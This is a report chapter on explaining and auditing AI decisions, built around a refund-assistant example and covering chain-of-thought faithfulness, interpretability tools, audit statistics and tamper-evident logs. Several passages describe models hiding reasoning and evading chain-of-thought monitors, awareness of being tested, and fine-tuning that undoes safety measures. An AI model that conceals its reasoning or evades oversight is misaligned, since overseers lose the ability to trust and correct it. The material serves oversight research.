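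The distinction is good, but the repeated attempts are weak support for it. If each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 independent chains would mention it about 89% of the time. Someone asking why the shop refused a particular customer has only the chain from that run, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time. She would then not learn what changed the answer, whether the chain is called unfaithful or incomplete. The tests that damage the text are more persuasive because they show that a chain can affect the answer even when it omits something important.

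### When the written reasoning is still informative

The best evidence for reading chains of thought comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR noticed that the hints it had copied from Anthropic's tests were trivially easy, so a model could use them at once and had no need to write about them. When a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, at least part of its work has to appear in the text.

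METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, and another hid it in a brainteaser quoted in an email. METR paired the clues with mathematics problems the models could not solve unaided, and required numerical rather than multiple-choice answers to make lucky guesses unlikely. It then looked at 21,272 runs with clues the models could not use without written reasoning. A model plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of these runs, and METR thought even those might be labelling errors.

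This standard is looser than Anthropic's because a chain that shows every major step counts as faithful, even if the model attributes the clue to a dream. By the stricter standard, which requires the chain to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even on hard clues.

METR also tested whether a reader could tell from the chain that a model had used a clue. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, was given each problem, the chain and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of the runs that didn't. It did almost as well when the clue was easy and the chain unfaithful. So a chain can be false in places and still reveal what the model was doing.

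Such a detector is less useful when the behaviour is rare. If one run in 100 used a clue, the detector would catch nearly all of those runs, but it would also wrongly flag about four of the other 99, so only about one flag in five would be right. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and it suspected that this might make them mention the clues more often. It therefore had expert prompters spend 119 hours trying to make the models hide their reasoning, and reports that the results survived modest pressure of this kind.

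The refund decision is too simple to meet METR's condition. A current model can compare 20 with 14 without writing anything down, so the engineer learns little about how the model decided from the sentence about the 14-day limit. She could expect to learn more from the written reasoning if the policy had six exceptions that depended on each other.

Results from 2026 suggest that fewer tasks now require written reasoning. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra showed a substantial decrease in monitorability (how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought). Davies and Bearman recount that Astra can do a much wider range of tasks with no chain of thought, and that it is much better than earlier OpenAI models at controlling what its chain contains. METR's reassuring result is about tasks that require written reasoning, so it covers fewer tasks as models get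 better at working without a chain of thought.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported milder findings. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models but still legible and informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its chain of thought, though scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving in the company's more powerful models. OpenAI says its findings on Astra come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary text. It thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

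Outsiders cannot easily compare these companies' claims. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports tests for all three kinds of unfaithfulness, and that Anthropic and OpenAI measure it differently. A developer could do well on tests with planted hints and have no published result on reworded text.

### Tracing a sum through the model

To find out what produced an output, researchers can study the numbers the model computes as it runs. These numbers are hard to interpret because a single artificial neuron usually has many unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, which imitates the original but is made of 30 million "features". Many of these correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the method in detail.

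The researchers ran a prompt through the replacement model and drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. They treated this graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the activity that corresponded to a feature in the original model. In the Dallas example, suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and replacing the Texas features with California ones made it answer "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step, since a model reciting a memorised sentence would have no separate representation of the state to replace.

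The clearest example is the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed two main paths working in parallel. One estimated the result at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits and something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer the model gave.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This method, which children learn at school, also gives 95, but it isn't the one in the graph. The researchers checked the graph for this conversation too and found the same features as before.

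The researchers attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, which mostly come from people who carry the 1. It learns to add through a separate process, in which training adjusts its weights until the answers come out right, so its explanations need not match its method. The same could be true of the refund. "The purchase was 20 days ago and the limit is 14" is what a shop assistant would write, so a language model would probably write it regardless of how it reached the decision.

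This evidence is better than a chain of thought, but it has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are a biased selection of successes. Even in those, they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, and the difference appears in the graph as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret.

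The method also takes the model's attention as given. Attention moves information from one place in the text to another, and the method doesn't explain why it moved what it did. In one example, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in French, and a crucial step did not show up properly in the graph because it worked by changing the attention. A refund decision could easily depend on such a step, since it has to connect a day count in one part of the prompt with a limit in another.

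### What the 2026 methods add

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that the model's internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text, rather than tracing a path.

At each layer ℓ, the model represents its current state as a long list of numbers, h_ℓ. The researchers measured how much a small change in h_ℓ would alter the state at the final layer, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 sample texts. The average is a matrix, J_ℓ. To read a state, they compute

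lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's table for turning a final state into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in the sampling formula at a temperature of 1. The averaging is meant to separate what the model is generally ready to put into words from what it is about to write in one text.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, though neither was in the prompt or the answer. In other tests, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in a piece of code and suspicious instructions planted in search results, and words such as "fake" appeared when the model was in a safety test. Removing the activity behind these words sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before, so that activity had been affecting what it did.

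Compared with 2025, this is more of an advance in reading what a model represents partway through its computation than in explaining how it gets from there to an answer. The lens produces a list of words, not the sequence of steps behind the answer. If "late" appeared in the lens during the refund run, the engineer would still need to suppress it and see whether the decision changed. The paper describes the lens as approximate and incomplete. It picks up concepts that correspond to single tokens, with extensions for some longer phrases, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

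Researchers have not managed to explain some behaviour this way. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism that makes open-weight models change a factual answer when an authority suggests another one. They tried seven kinds of internal analysis and could not isolate a compact mechanism. Their methods may have missed one, or the computation may be spread too widely through the model to have a specific location.

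All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so a shop that rents its model can't use them. A shop that runs a model with open weights could, and the website Neuronpedia has Jacobian lens readings for some open models. But the shop would still need someone who knows how to interpret the readings, an expense that is hard to justify for a refund.

### A true explanation that misses the fault

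Suppose all of this work succeeds in the first version of the refund case. Researchers trace the model, confirm their graph with experiments and establish that the model took the limit from the policy text, compared it with the day count and refused because 20 is more than 14. "The policy says 14 days" is then a faithful explanation of why the model refused. But nobody has found the fault, which is in the lookup.

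A customer who wrote on day 20 last year, when the 14-day policy was in force, could have produced the same prompt, computation and refusal, and that refusal would have been correct. The faithful explanation is identical in the two cases, so it can't reveal which refusal was a mistake. The shop's policy changed between them, and nothing in the prompt shows that. In the formula for a run's outcome, the explanation covers what the weights w did with the prompt, while the error came in with the fetched data d.

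If the program had included the policy's expiry date in the prompt, someone could reasonably ask why the model had ignored it, and an explanation of the model might lead to the fault. Without the date, a better account of the model's arithmetic does not help. It may even do harm, because a member of staff who reads that the model applied the limit correctly could close the complaint while the customer still has the wrong information about her rights under the shop's policy.

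A reader who has the model's reasoning may still miss an error in it. Li and colleagues had a model examine 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to the step where the model identifies a flaw. Removing that pattern changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the written step corresponded to something the model used.

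They then gave a jury of three OpenAI language models the code, the model's reasoning, its answer and the reference answer, and asked it to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human labels 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across the three models whose work it judged, it recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other far more than the jury agreed with either, so the material did contain the necessary information.

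In one analysis, the model wrongly claimed that hidden null characters in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory, and the jury unanimously accepted the claim. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the first null character, so the program reserves enough memory for what it copies. The experts found the error by checking the argument against how the functions work, just as the engineer found the lookup fault by checking the prompt against the shop's current policy.

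## How an audit tests a system against a standard

The engineer who read the trace from day 20 started from a single complaint, so she can tell that customer what went wrong, but she doesn't know how many others were wrongly refused. An auditor starts from a standard and checks whether the system meets it across all the decisions the standard covers.

### From the standard to the remedy

An audit of the refund assistant would go through six stages: standard, scope, evidence, test, finding and remedy.

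The standard has to be precise enough for two auditors to apply it the same way. "The assistant treats customers fairly" is too vague, since people could look at the same refusals and disagree. A usable standard would be "At most 1% of the assistant's decisions are wrongful refusals, and a refusal is wrongful if the policy in force on the day of the request allowed the refund."

Some laws also set vague standards. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses this law as a case study. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant", but don't specify which assumption the auditor is trying to reject. They also leave open whether she should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

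The scope defines which parts of the system, which period and which customers the audit covers. A badly chosen scope can make the audit miss a fault. For example, an auditor who tested only the language model would have missed the day-20 fault, which was in the lookup.

For evidence, she can read stored traces, which show what happened to real customers, or send the assistant invented requests. Invented requests let her test situations that haven't come up yet, such as a request on the day the policy changes. She can also use them before the shop launches the assistant, when there are no traces.

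For each decision in her sample, the auditor looks up the purchase date and the policy in force on the day of the request, works out what the assistant should have decided, and compares that with its actual decision. She must take the policy from the shop's archive, not the trace, because the trace of the day-20 refusal contains the wrong policy.

The auditor reports the number of wrongful refusals, the sample size and whether the assistant met the standard. She shouldn't conclude that the assistant works well, because she didn't test that.

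The shop has to fix any failure the audit finds. Cen and Alur concede that a statistical test doesn't necessarily show what a developer should do about a failure, or whether the system made a mistake in a particular case. So an engineer has to examine the traces of the failed requests to find the fault. After the repair, the auditor should draw a fresh sample, because the shop may have fixed only the cases in her report.

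Researchers also call some investigations audits that don't follow this order. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) distinguishes "Bobby" audits, which check an algorithm against a condition fixed in advance, from "Sherlock" audits, which are looser investigations. Bobby audits are easier to use in a prosecution, but they are delicate because they run on real users' data. Sherlock auditors make up their own data, mostly to build an imitation of the algorithm that they can study. Only Bobby audits count as audits in this report's sense, though a Sherlock investigation may lead people to discover that they need a standard.

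### What independence adds

An auditor may read the same traces as an engineer, but the engineer picks runs that went wrong and is free to change the system until they go right. The auditor has to read a random sample of runs, including hundreds that nobody complained about. Complaints alone would mislead her, since some customers accept a wrongful refusal without complaining. She also needs the system to stay the same while she tests it.

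The engineer also works for the shop. If she counted the wrongful refusals, her manager could pick a month with few of them, drop awkward cases as "technical errors" or keep the result private. An independent auditor takes these choices away from people who benefit from a good result, even if she is no better at counting.

Cen and Alur distinguish auditors by their degree of independence. Internal auditors belong to the audited organisation, and external auditors are outsiders whom it hires. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, don't work for it. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, call an audit "adversarial" if it is independent and the algorithm's creators did not commission it.

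Verma and colleagues report that the public doesn't regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. Cen and Alur give an example that supports this view. Around 2017, part of Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. In 2019, the company's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic or low-quality material. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

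### Auditing as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, the usual statistical method for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to overturn a starting assumption. They write f for the system and g for the requirement, defined so that the system complies when g(f) is zero or less. If r is the share of the refund assistant's decisions that are wrongful refusals, the shop's requirement is

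g(f) = r − 0.01

The auditor can't observe r directly. She has evidence, such as a sample of decisions, and a decision rule that turns the evidence into a verdict. She also needs a tolerance, which is how often she is willing to reject the starting assumption when it is true. She needs assumptions about how the evidence arose too, because without them she can't calculate how often her rule gives the wrong verdict.

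Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis, which is the starting assumption, to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that the shop complies, the null hypothesis is g(f) ≤ 0. She reports a violation only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis, so she bears the burden of proof. If she presumes that the shop does not comply, the null hypothesis is g(f) > 0. The shop fails unless the evidence is strong enough to clear it, so the shop bears the burden.

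### Three hundred refund decisions

Suppose the auditor draws 300 decisions at random from the past year and finds no wrongful refusal. If the true share is r, the chance of drawing 300 decisions without one is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, the same formula the engineer used for repeated calls to the model. The auditor looks for the r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

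So her 95% upper bound is about 1%. If wrongful refusals made up more than 1% of all decisions, over 95% of samples of 300 would contain at least one. The bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the sample size (here 3/300), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

If the shop made 50,000 decisions last year, the auditor still can't rule out that just under 1% of them, or almost 500, were wrongful refusals.

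The bound also doesn't apply to every group of customers. Last year's policy does harm only between day 15 and day 30. If 12 of the 300 requests came in that period, the same calculation for those 12 gives an upper bound of about 22%. An auditor who suspects this fault should draw a separate, larger sample from those days.

If the sample does contain wrongful refusals, the verdict can depend on the presumption. With a tolerance of 5%, the results are:

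| Wrongful refusals among 300 decisions | If the auditor presumes compliance | If the auditor presumes non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No violation shown | Passes |
| 1 to 6 | No violation shown | Fails |
| 7 or more | Violation | Fails |

An auditor who presumes compliance needs at least seven wrongful refusals to report a violation. A shop exactly at the 1% limit would produce seven or more in only about 3% of samples, but six or more in about 8%, which is above the risk of a false finding she accepts. With one to six wrongful refusals, whether the shop passes depends on whether compliance or violation was presumed before the audit began.

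A finding of "no violation shown" is weak evidence of compliance. A shop with twice the permitted rate would produce seven or more wrongful refusals in only about 39% of samples, so the audit would usually miss it. Cen and Alur point out that a statistical test can reject a null hypothesis but never confirm it. If an auditor presumes that an employer in New York complies with the law, and the employer does comply, collecting more data "until it is significant" makes no sense.

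The presumption also affects how much data companies want to provide. Suppose the shop with twice the permitted rate gave the auditor 30 decisions instead of 300. If she presumed compliance, her chance of catching it would drop from 39% to about 12%. Cen and Alur argue that Local Law 144 gives employers an incentive to provide less data if auditors presume compliance, because it doesn't specify the period the data must cover. If the auditor presumed noncompliance, the shop would want to provide more data, since even with no wrongful refusals in 30 decisions, the upper bound on its wrongful refusal rate would be nearly 10%.

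The more requirements an auditor checks, the more likely the auditor is to wrongly report a violation. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of this error on each of 20 independent tests could have up to a 64% chance of reporting at least one violation by a system that meets every requirement. Cen and Alur leave this problem for future work.

### When the log is biased or incomplete

These figures assume that every decision had the same chance of getting into the sample. Suppose instead that a share m of the decisions is missing from the log, and that the auditor's sample gives an upper bound b for the rest. In the worst case, every missing decision was a wrongful refusal, so her bound for all decisions is

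(1 − m) × b + m

If b is 1% and 2% of decisions are missing, the bound rises to about 3%. If 10% are missing, it rises to about 11%, which is useless for a 1% standard. If the auditor doesn't know how many are missing, she has no bound.

The worst case is plausible because the same fault can damage both a decision and its record. Suppose the lookup uses an old copy of the policy whenever the policy server is down, and the logging program stores its traces on that same server. Runs that used the wrong policy would then have no traces. Sampling 30,000 logged decisions instead of 300 would not reveal the problem. The auditor might notice the gap if she compared the number of traces with a separate count, such as the number of decision emails the shop sent.

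Even if the log is complete, a shop that picks the 300 decisions itself can pick favorable ones, which makes the calculation meaningless. The New York rules let an employer leave out certain historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses this. They also forbid auditors to use inferred data about race or sex, so applicants who didn't report these are left out of that part of the analysis. If they differ from the applicants who did, the result may be wrong for applicants as a whole.

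Even if a log is complete and the sample from it is random, the records may not be genuine, so an auditor has to check that separately.

### What each kind of access allows

Cen and Alur consider four things that a developer could open to an auditor, including the training data, the training procedure and the "skeleton". An auditor could see from the training data whether some group of people is missing or over-represented, and from the training procedure what the developer rewarded. For example, an early look at Facebook's weighting of reactions might have made the company justify it. The skeleton is the model's architecture and the way the system's components fit together, without the weights. X published code of this kind, from which the public learned that half of the posts a user sees come from accounts the user follows.

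The fourth is the trained model. Cen and Alur think auditors need at least black-box access to it, because the same data, procedure or skeleton can produce many models that behave differently, so only tests on the finished model give evidence about the one in use. Black-box tests are also fairly cheap, reveal few trade secrets, and keep working when the developer changes the model's design.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need much more than this minimum. The paper sorts access into black-box, grey-box, white-box and "outside-the-box", a term it introduces for access to information about how people developed and deployed the system. The last column of the table also draws on Cen and Alur.

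| Access | What the auditor has | What she can find | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of her choice and the resulting outputs | Failures on the inputs she tries, and how often they occur | Rare failures, and which component caused a failure |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Weak points that those probabilities reveal | Whatever she needs the full weights or gradients to find |
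| White-box | Weights, internal activity and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Failures that are hard to trigger, hidden abilities, and what the model represents internally | Mistakes in the developer's data and methods, and the reasons for them |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results | Where a problem came from, and where to aim further tests | How the finished model behaves, unless she can also test it |

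In the refund case, suppose the model approves a request on day 20 but gives "refuse" a probability of 45%. At temperature zero, an auditor with black-box access would see only the approval. With grey-box access, she would also see how close the decision was, and could try slightly different wording.

White-box access helps most when an auditor is looking for the worst a system can do. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would affect the output, so she can move towards a failure step by step instead of guessing. This is harder with text than with images, because words can't change by tiny amounts, but researchers have found ways around that. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using white-box access to an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. So a black-box auditor can get some of the benefits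 of white-box access if a similar model has open weights.

Further training can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety measures in some language models by training them on a few harmful examples. Someone who can only send prompts may never see those abilities, but they could matter a great deal if the weights leak or the developer publishes them.

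White-box access can also give better evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the model's internal activity, she can test whether that activity differs between users who say they are conservative and those who say they are liberal. If no classifier can distinguish the two groups from that activity, the model is unlikely to adjust its answers to their politics. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has scaled up a thorough analysis, which fits the mixed results of the tracing experiments on Claude.

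They also write that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. The 1% bound on wrongful refusals is consistent with this because it assumes that the sample is random. The bound applies only to the requests that customers have sent, not future ones. A random sample can also easily miss rare wrongful refusals. If one request in 1,000 contains a phrase that always causes a wrongful refusal, 300 random decisions will include no such request about 74% of the time.

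Casper and colleagues reported that, as of January 2024, developers did most evaluations of their own unreleased or proprietary AI systems and chose which results to publish. Some voluntarily gave outside auditors access. As far as the public knew, this was black-box access with limited background information, such as model cards (short descriptions of a model). There were no widely adopted norms for access, so what one evaluator received is a poor guide to what a later one will receive. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors state what access they had and which methods they used, because a report of no problems means little without this information.

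### Standards that concern only outcomes

How much access an auditor needs depends on the standard the system is tested against. The two papers on access disagree less than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues mainly discuss hidden dangers and causes of failure.

Local Law 144 is about outcomes, so an auditor calculates how often the hiring tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity, then compares the rates. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access, provided the auditor knows what the tool's real applicants are like. The shop's standard is also about outcomes. An auditor can count wrongful refusals without reading the program or knowing why the model refuses anyone, so she doesn't need published code or an explanation of the model.

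This weakens the case for treating publication or explanation as a precondition for accountability, but companies can also take the argument too far. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is plausible for the shop's 1% standard, but much less so for a standard such as "the assistant must not consider whether the customer has complained before", since the assistant might take complaints into account without changing the totals an auditor would check.

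Casper and colleagues warn that, even under an outcome standard, a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and the bias may show up later with different applicants. They also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Randomly sampled past decisions protect against this better than a fixed set of questions, because the developer can't know in advance which decisions the auditor will draw.

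### One code audit among 176 studies

Academic auditors have mostly worked from outputs. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024), which Bekavac and Mayer cite in their audit of X's code, reviews 176 studies, some of which used more than one method. All are peer-reviewed audits of online platforms that ordinary people can use directly, selected from 3,590 papers published up to the end of 2024.

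| Method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Collecting results without imitating a particular kind of user | 87 |
| Collecting results while imitating particular users | 48 |
| Crowdsourcing | 32 |
| Using a platform's own features, always in studies of advertising | 10 |
| Experiments by the platform itself | 3 |
| Reading source code | 1 |

Urman and colleagues found only one code audit, Weber and Kosterich's study of 59 open-source news apps, and attribute the scarcity to large companies mostly keeping their code closed. Their count leaves out systems that the public can't use directly. An earlier review found more code audits because it included these systems. Neither count would include a company's unpublished internal audits.

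The studies also covered a narrow range of countries and languages. Of the 176, 100 included data from the United States, 132 focused explicitly on English, and none focused on Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers. Urman and colleagues warn that the same algorithm can produce different results in another country or language because it has different material to choose from. For the same reason, an auditor who drew 300 refund requests in English shouldn't apply her 1% bound to customers who write in Hindi.

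Output audits and code audits can support each other. Bekavac and Mayer mention a study by Twitter, before it became X, which found that the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries studied. The result doesn't show where the effect comes from. Someone with the code could look for the source in the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights or the advantages for paying users, and would then know which part to test next.

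### Records of the whole process

Auditors sometimes need to know who could have prevented a failure, and the traces may not show this. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes "reviewability", which means keeping records of the whole process around a model, including what people did. The records should allow someone to assess a single decision as well as the process that produced it.

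The first records come from commissioning, when an organisation decides what it wants a system for, assesses the risks and buys what it needs. For the refund assistant, these records would include the contract with the model's vendor, which should require the vendor to give auditors information. The vendor would also hold most of the records of model building, which cover data collection, training and testing.

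Once the assistant is in use, the shop would record how it set the assistant up, what the assistant decided and what happened to customers afterwards. These records would include the traces and a note of who added the new policy to the folder and left the old one in place. Cobbe and colleagues also treat investigation as a separate stage, so the shop would keep past audit reports and a record of how it responded to them.

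Cobbe and colleagues took the idea from English administrative law, the law on decisions by public bodies. Courts generally ask whether a public body reached its decision properly, rather than whether the decision was right. A decision-maker must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and must not rely on information that is wrong. Cobbe and colleagues don't argue that private companies should have the same legal duties. But the approach suits the day-20 refusal, since a reviewer could find the outdated policy in the trace without having to explain the model.

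This kind of review also catches failures that an outcome audit would miss. If the assistant read last year's policy and refused on day 40, the refusal would be correct under both policies, so the auditor wouldn't count it as a failure. A reviewer who checked which policy the assistant used would still find the fault.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate recording creates privacy risks and can bury useful information, while incomplete records can point to the wrong cause. If the shop kept records only of its model calls, a reviewer would see the model refusing many customers and might well blame it. Organisations should therefore choose records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who will use them. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because the shop has to guess what a future reviewer will want to know. Cobbe and colleagues observe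 that people often don't record organisational decisions because it doesn't occur to them that anyone will need the records.

### Who pays the auditor and who acts on the findings

An external auditor normally has a contract with the company she audits, and the contract can set the scope. If she hopes to be hired again, she has a reason to accept a narrow scope or soften her wording. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but in the United States they must avoid conflicts of interest and follow the common standards of a public oversight board. Verma and colleagues describe AI auditing as a newer field that lacks the established tools, measures and expertise of financial auditing, which makes it easier for a weak audit to pass as a thorough one.

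Auditors whom the company doesn't pay avoid this conflict, but they often get less evidence. Cen and Alur note that third-party auditors sometimes don't tell the organisation that they are auditing it, and so have minimal access. A journalist could send the refund assistant hundreds of invented requests, but she couldn't draw a random sample of real decisions without the shop's cooperation.

Even a thorough, independent audit may change nothing. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge the general criticism that audits document harms people already know about, put the burden of scrutiny on outsiders and leave the power to act with the audited company. They accept that this applies to their own work, which was possible only because X chose to publish its code. Similarly, the refund auditor can report seven wrongful refusals among 300 decisions and recommend that the shop delete last year's policy, but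 the shop can keep the file unless a contract, a regulator or a court obliges it to act.

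## Checking that the disclosed code, model and records are the real ones

The auditor who found wrongful refusals among 300 decisions assumed that the shop had given her genuine records. A dishonest shop could have edited them first. A company can also publish one program and run another, and a vendor that rents out a model can switch to a cheaper one without telling its customers.

People may doubt that a published rule decided their own cases. Kroll and colleagues add, in a shorter version of their argument, that it is very hard to tell which software a computer is running at a given moment. Many American jurisdictions, for example, require voting software to be certified. In many cases, though, officials have used newer, uncertified versions because they wanted bug fixes or extra functions, so the certificate didn't describe the software that voters used.

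Logs are ordinary files, and intruders often rewrite them to hide what they did. To prevent this, organisations restrict access to important logs or send them to a separate machine. These measures don't protect the customer if the shop itself rewrites the logs, because the shop controls both machines.

Kroll and colleagues want operators to be able to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they decided every case by consistently applying an announced set of rules. The operator must fix the rule before knowing whom it will affect, and each decision must be reproducible from the rule and the inputs. If the rule involves a random draw, no interested party may control the draw.

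### Sealing a rule in advance

A cryptographic commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that have the same hash.

Suppose the shop has a secret rule against fraud: "A member of staff checks the request if the customer has had more than 4 refunds this year." If the rule were public, dishonest customers would stop at four. But a customer whose request gets checked may suspect that the shop invented the rule for her. The shop can prepare for this complaint as follows:

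1. It writes down the rule and picks a long random number, which it keeps secret.
2. It computes the hash of the rule and the secret number together, and publishes the hash somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
3. It handles requests under the rule.
4. If the customer complains, it shows the rule and the number to a court, which computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

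If the shop had changed "4" to "3" after seeing her request, the hashes would differ. Without the secret number, anyone who suspected the wording could work out the figure by hashing the sentence with 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matched.

The shop must publish only one commitment for each period. Otherwise it could seal ten rules and open the most convenient one. It could also refuse to open the envelope, or claim to have lost the number. Observers would then know something was wrong, but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could assume the worst about the missing rule, as courts may when someone destroys evidence.

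### Chaining the entries of a log

Hashes can also protect a log. In a hash-chained log, the hash of each entry covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here are two refund entries, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Contents | What the shop hashes | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 September, 10:14. Day 20. Policy text "14 days". Refused | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
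| 2 | 21 September, 10:31. Day 8. Policy text "14 days". Approved | 7c1e and entry 2 | b940 |

Suppose the shop includes "b940" in its email to the second customer. A month later, someone at the shop tries to hide the wrongful refusal by changing "Day 20" to "Day 40" in the first entry. The first hash changes, so the second changes too and no longer matches the one in the email. The second customer has evidence that someone altered the log, although he knows nothing about the first customer's request. Deleting the first entry would have the same effect.

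The chain can't expose tampering if only the shop holds the hashes, because the shop can edit an entry and quickly recompute every hash from that point on. Someone outside the shop has to keep a recent hash, and the shop can still easily change any entries added after it. The chain also preserves any false entries the shop wrote in the first place.

### Proving a decision without showing the rule

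Opening a commitment to check it reveals the rule. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. In the scheme that Kroll and colleagues describe, the decision-maker publishes separate commitments to the rule, the inputs in one case, and the decision. It then publishes a proof that applying the rule to those inputs gives that decision. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing any of the three. If every customer's proof refers to the same commitment to the rule, the customers know that the decision-maker used one rule for all of them. The method can also prove that a decision has a certain property, for example that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if her gender had been reversed.

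Whether a valid proof exists can depend on what the operator commits to. In the day-20 case, if A is the assistant's program, including the model, and B includes the policy text that the lookup returned, the shop could produce a valid proof, because the program did turn last year's text into a refusal. But if A is the rule "approve within 30 days" and B contains only the two dates, no valid proof of the refusal exists, and the shop would discover its mistake when it tried to make one.

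### A visa lottery that applicants could check

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department grants 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The department groups applicants by country of birth, puts each group in random order, and takes people from the top until it reaches the number a legal formula sets for that country. Some applicants suspect the department favours certain people. This suspicion can endanger winners at home, where others may conclude they secretly worked for the United States. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management led to incorrect results.

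Publishing the program wouldn't settle these doubts. The program apparently takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat a draw. An official could rerun a fair program until a favourite won. Someone with a 1% chance in each draw would win at least one of 300 draws about 95% of the time. The department also can't publish the applications, because applicants want privacy.

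In the proposed redesign, the department publishes a commitment to its software long before the draw, and another to all the applications. The program takes its random numbers from a recorded seed, so the draw can be repeated. The department could build the seed from a number drawn at a public ceremony, a value it had committed to earlier, and data unique to each application, so that it couldn't steer the result. Finally, the department publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications, produces the announced winners. A court could later open the commitments and repeat the draw.

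The source of the seed needs protection too. An employee of an American lottery association received a ten-year sentence after he installed software on the machine that drew the numbers and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

Kroll and colleagues also admit that the department could secretly add "shills", applications from people who don't exist. If one won, the department could give the visa to anyone it liked, and the proof would still be valid. They say this is technically difficult to prevent, and point to methods from secure electronic voting.

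### From a published file to a running machine

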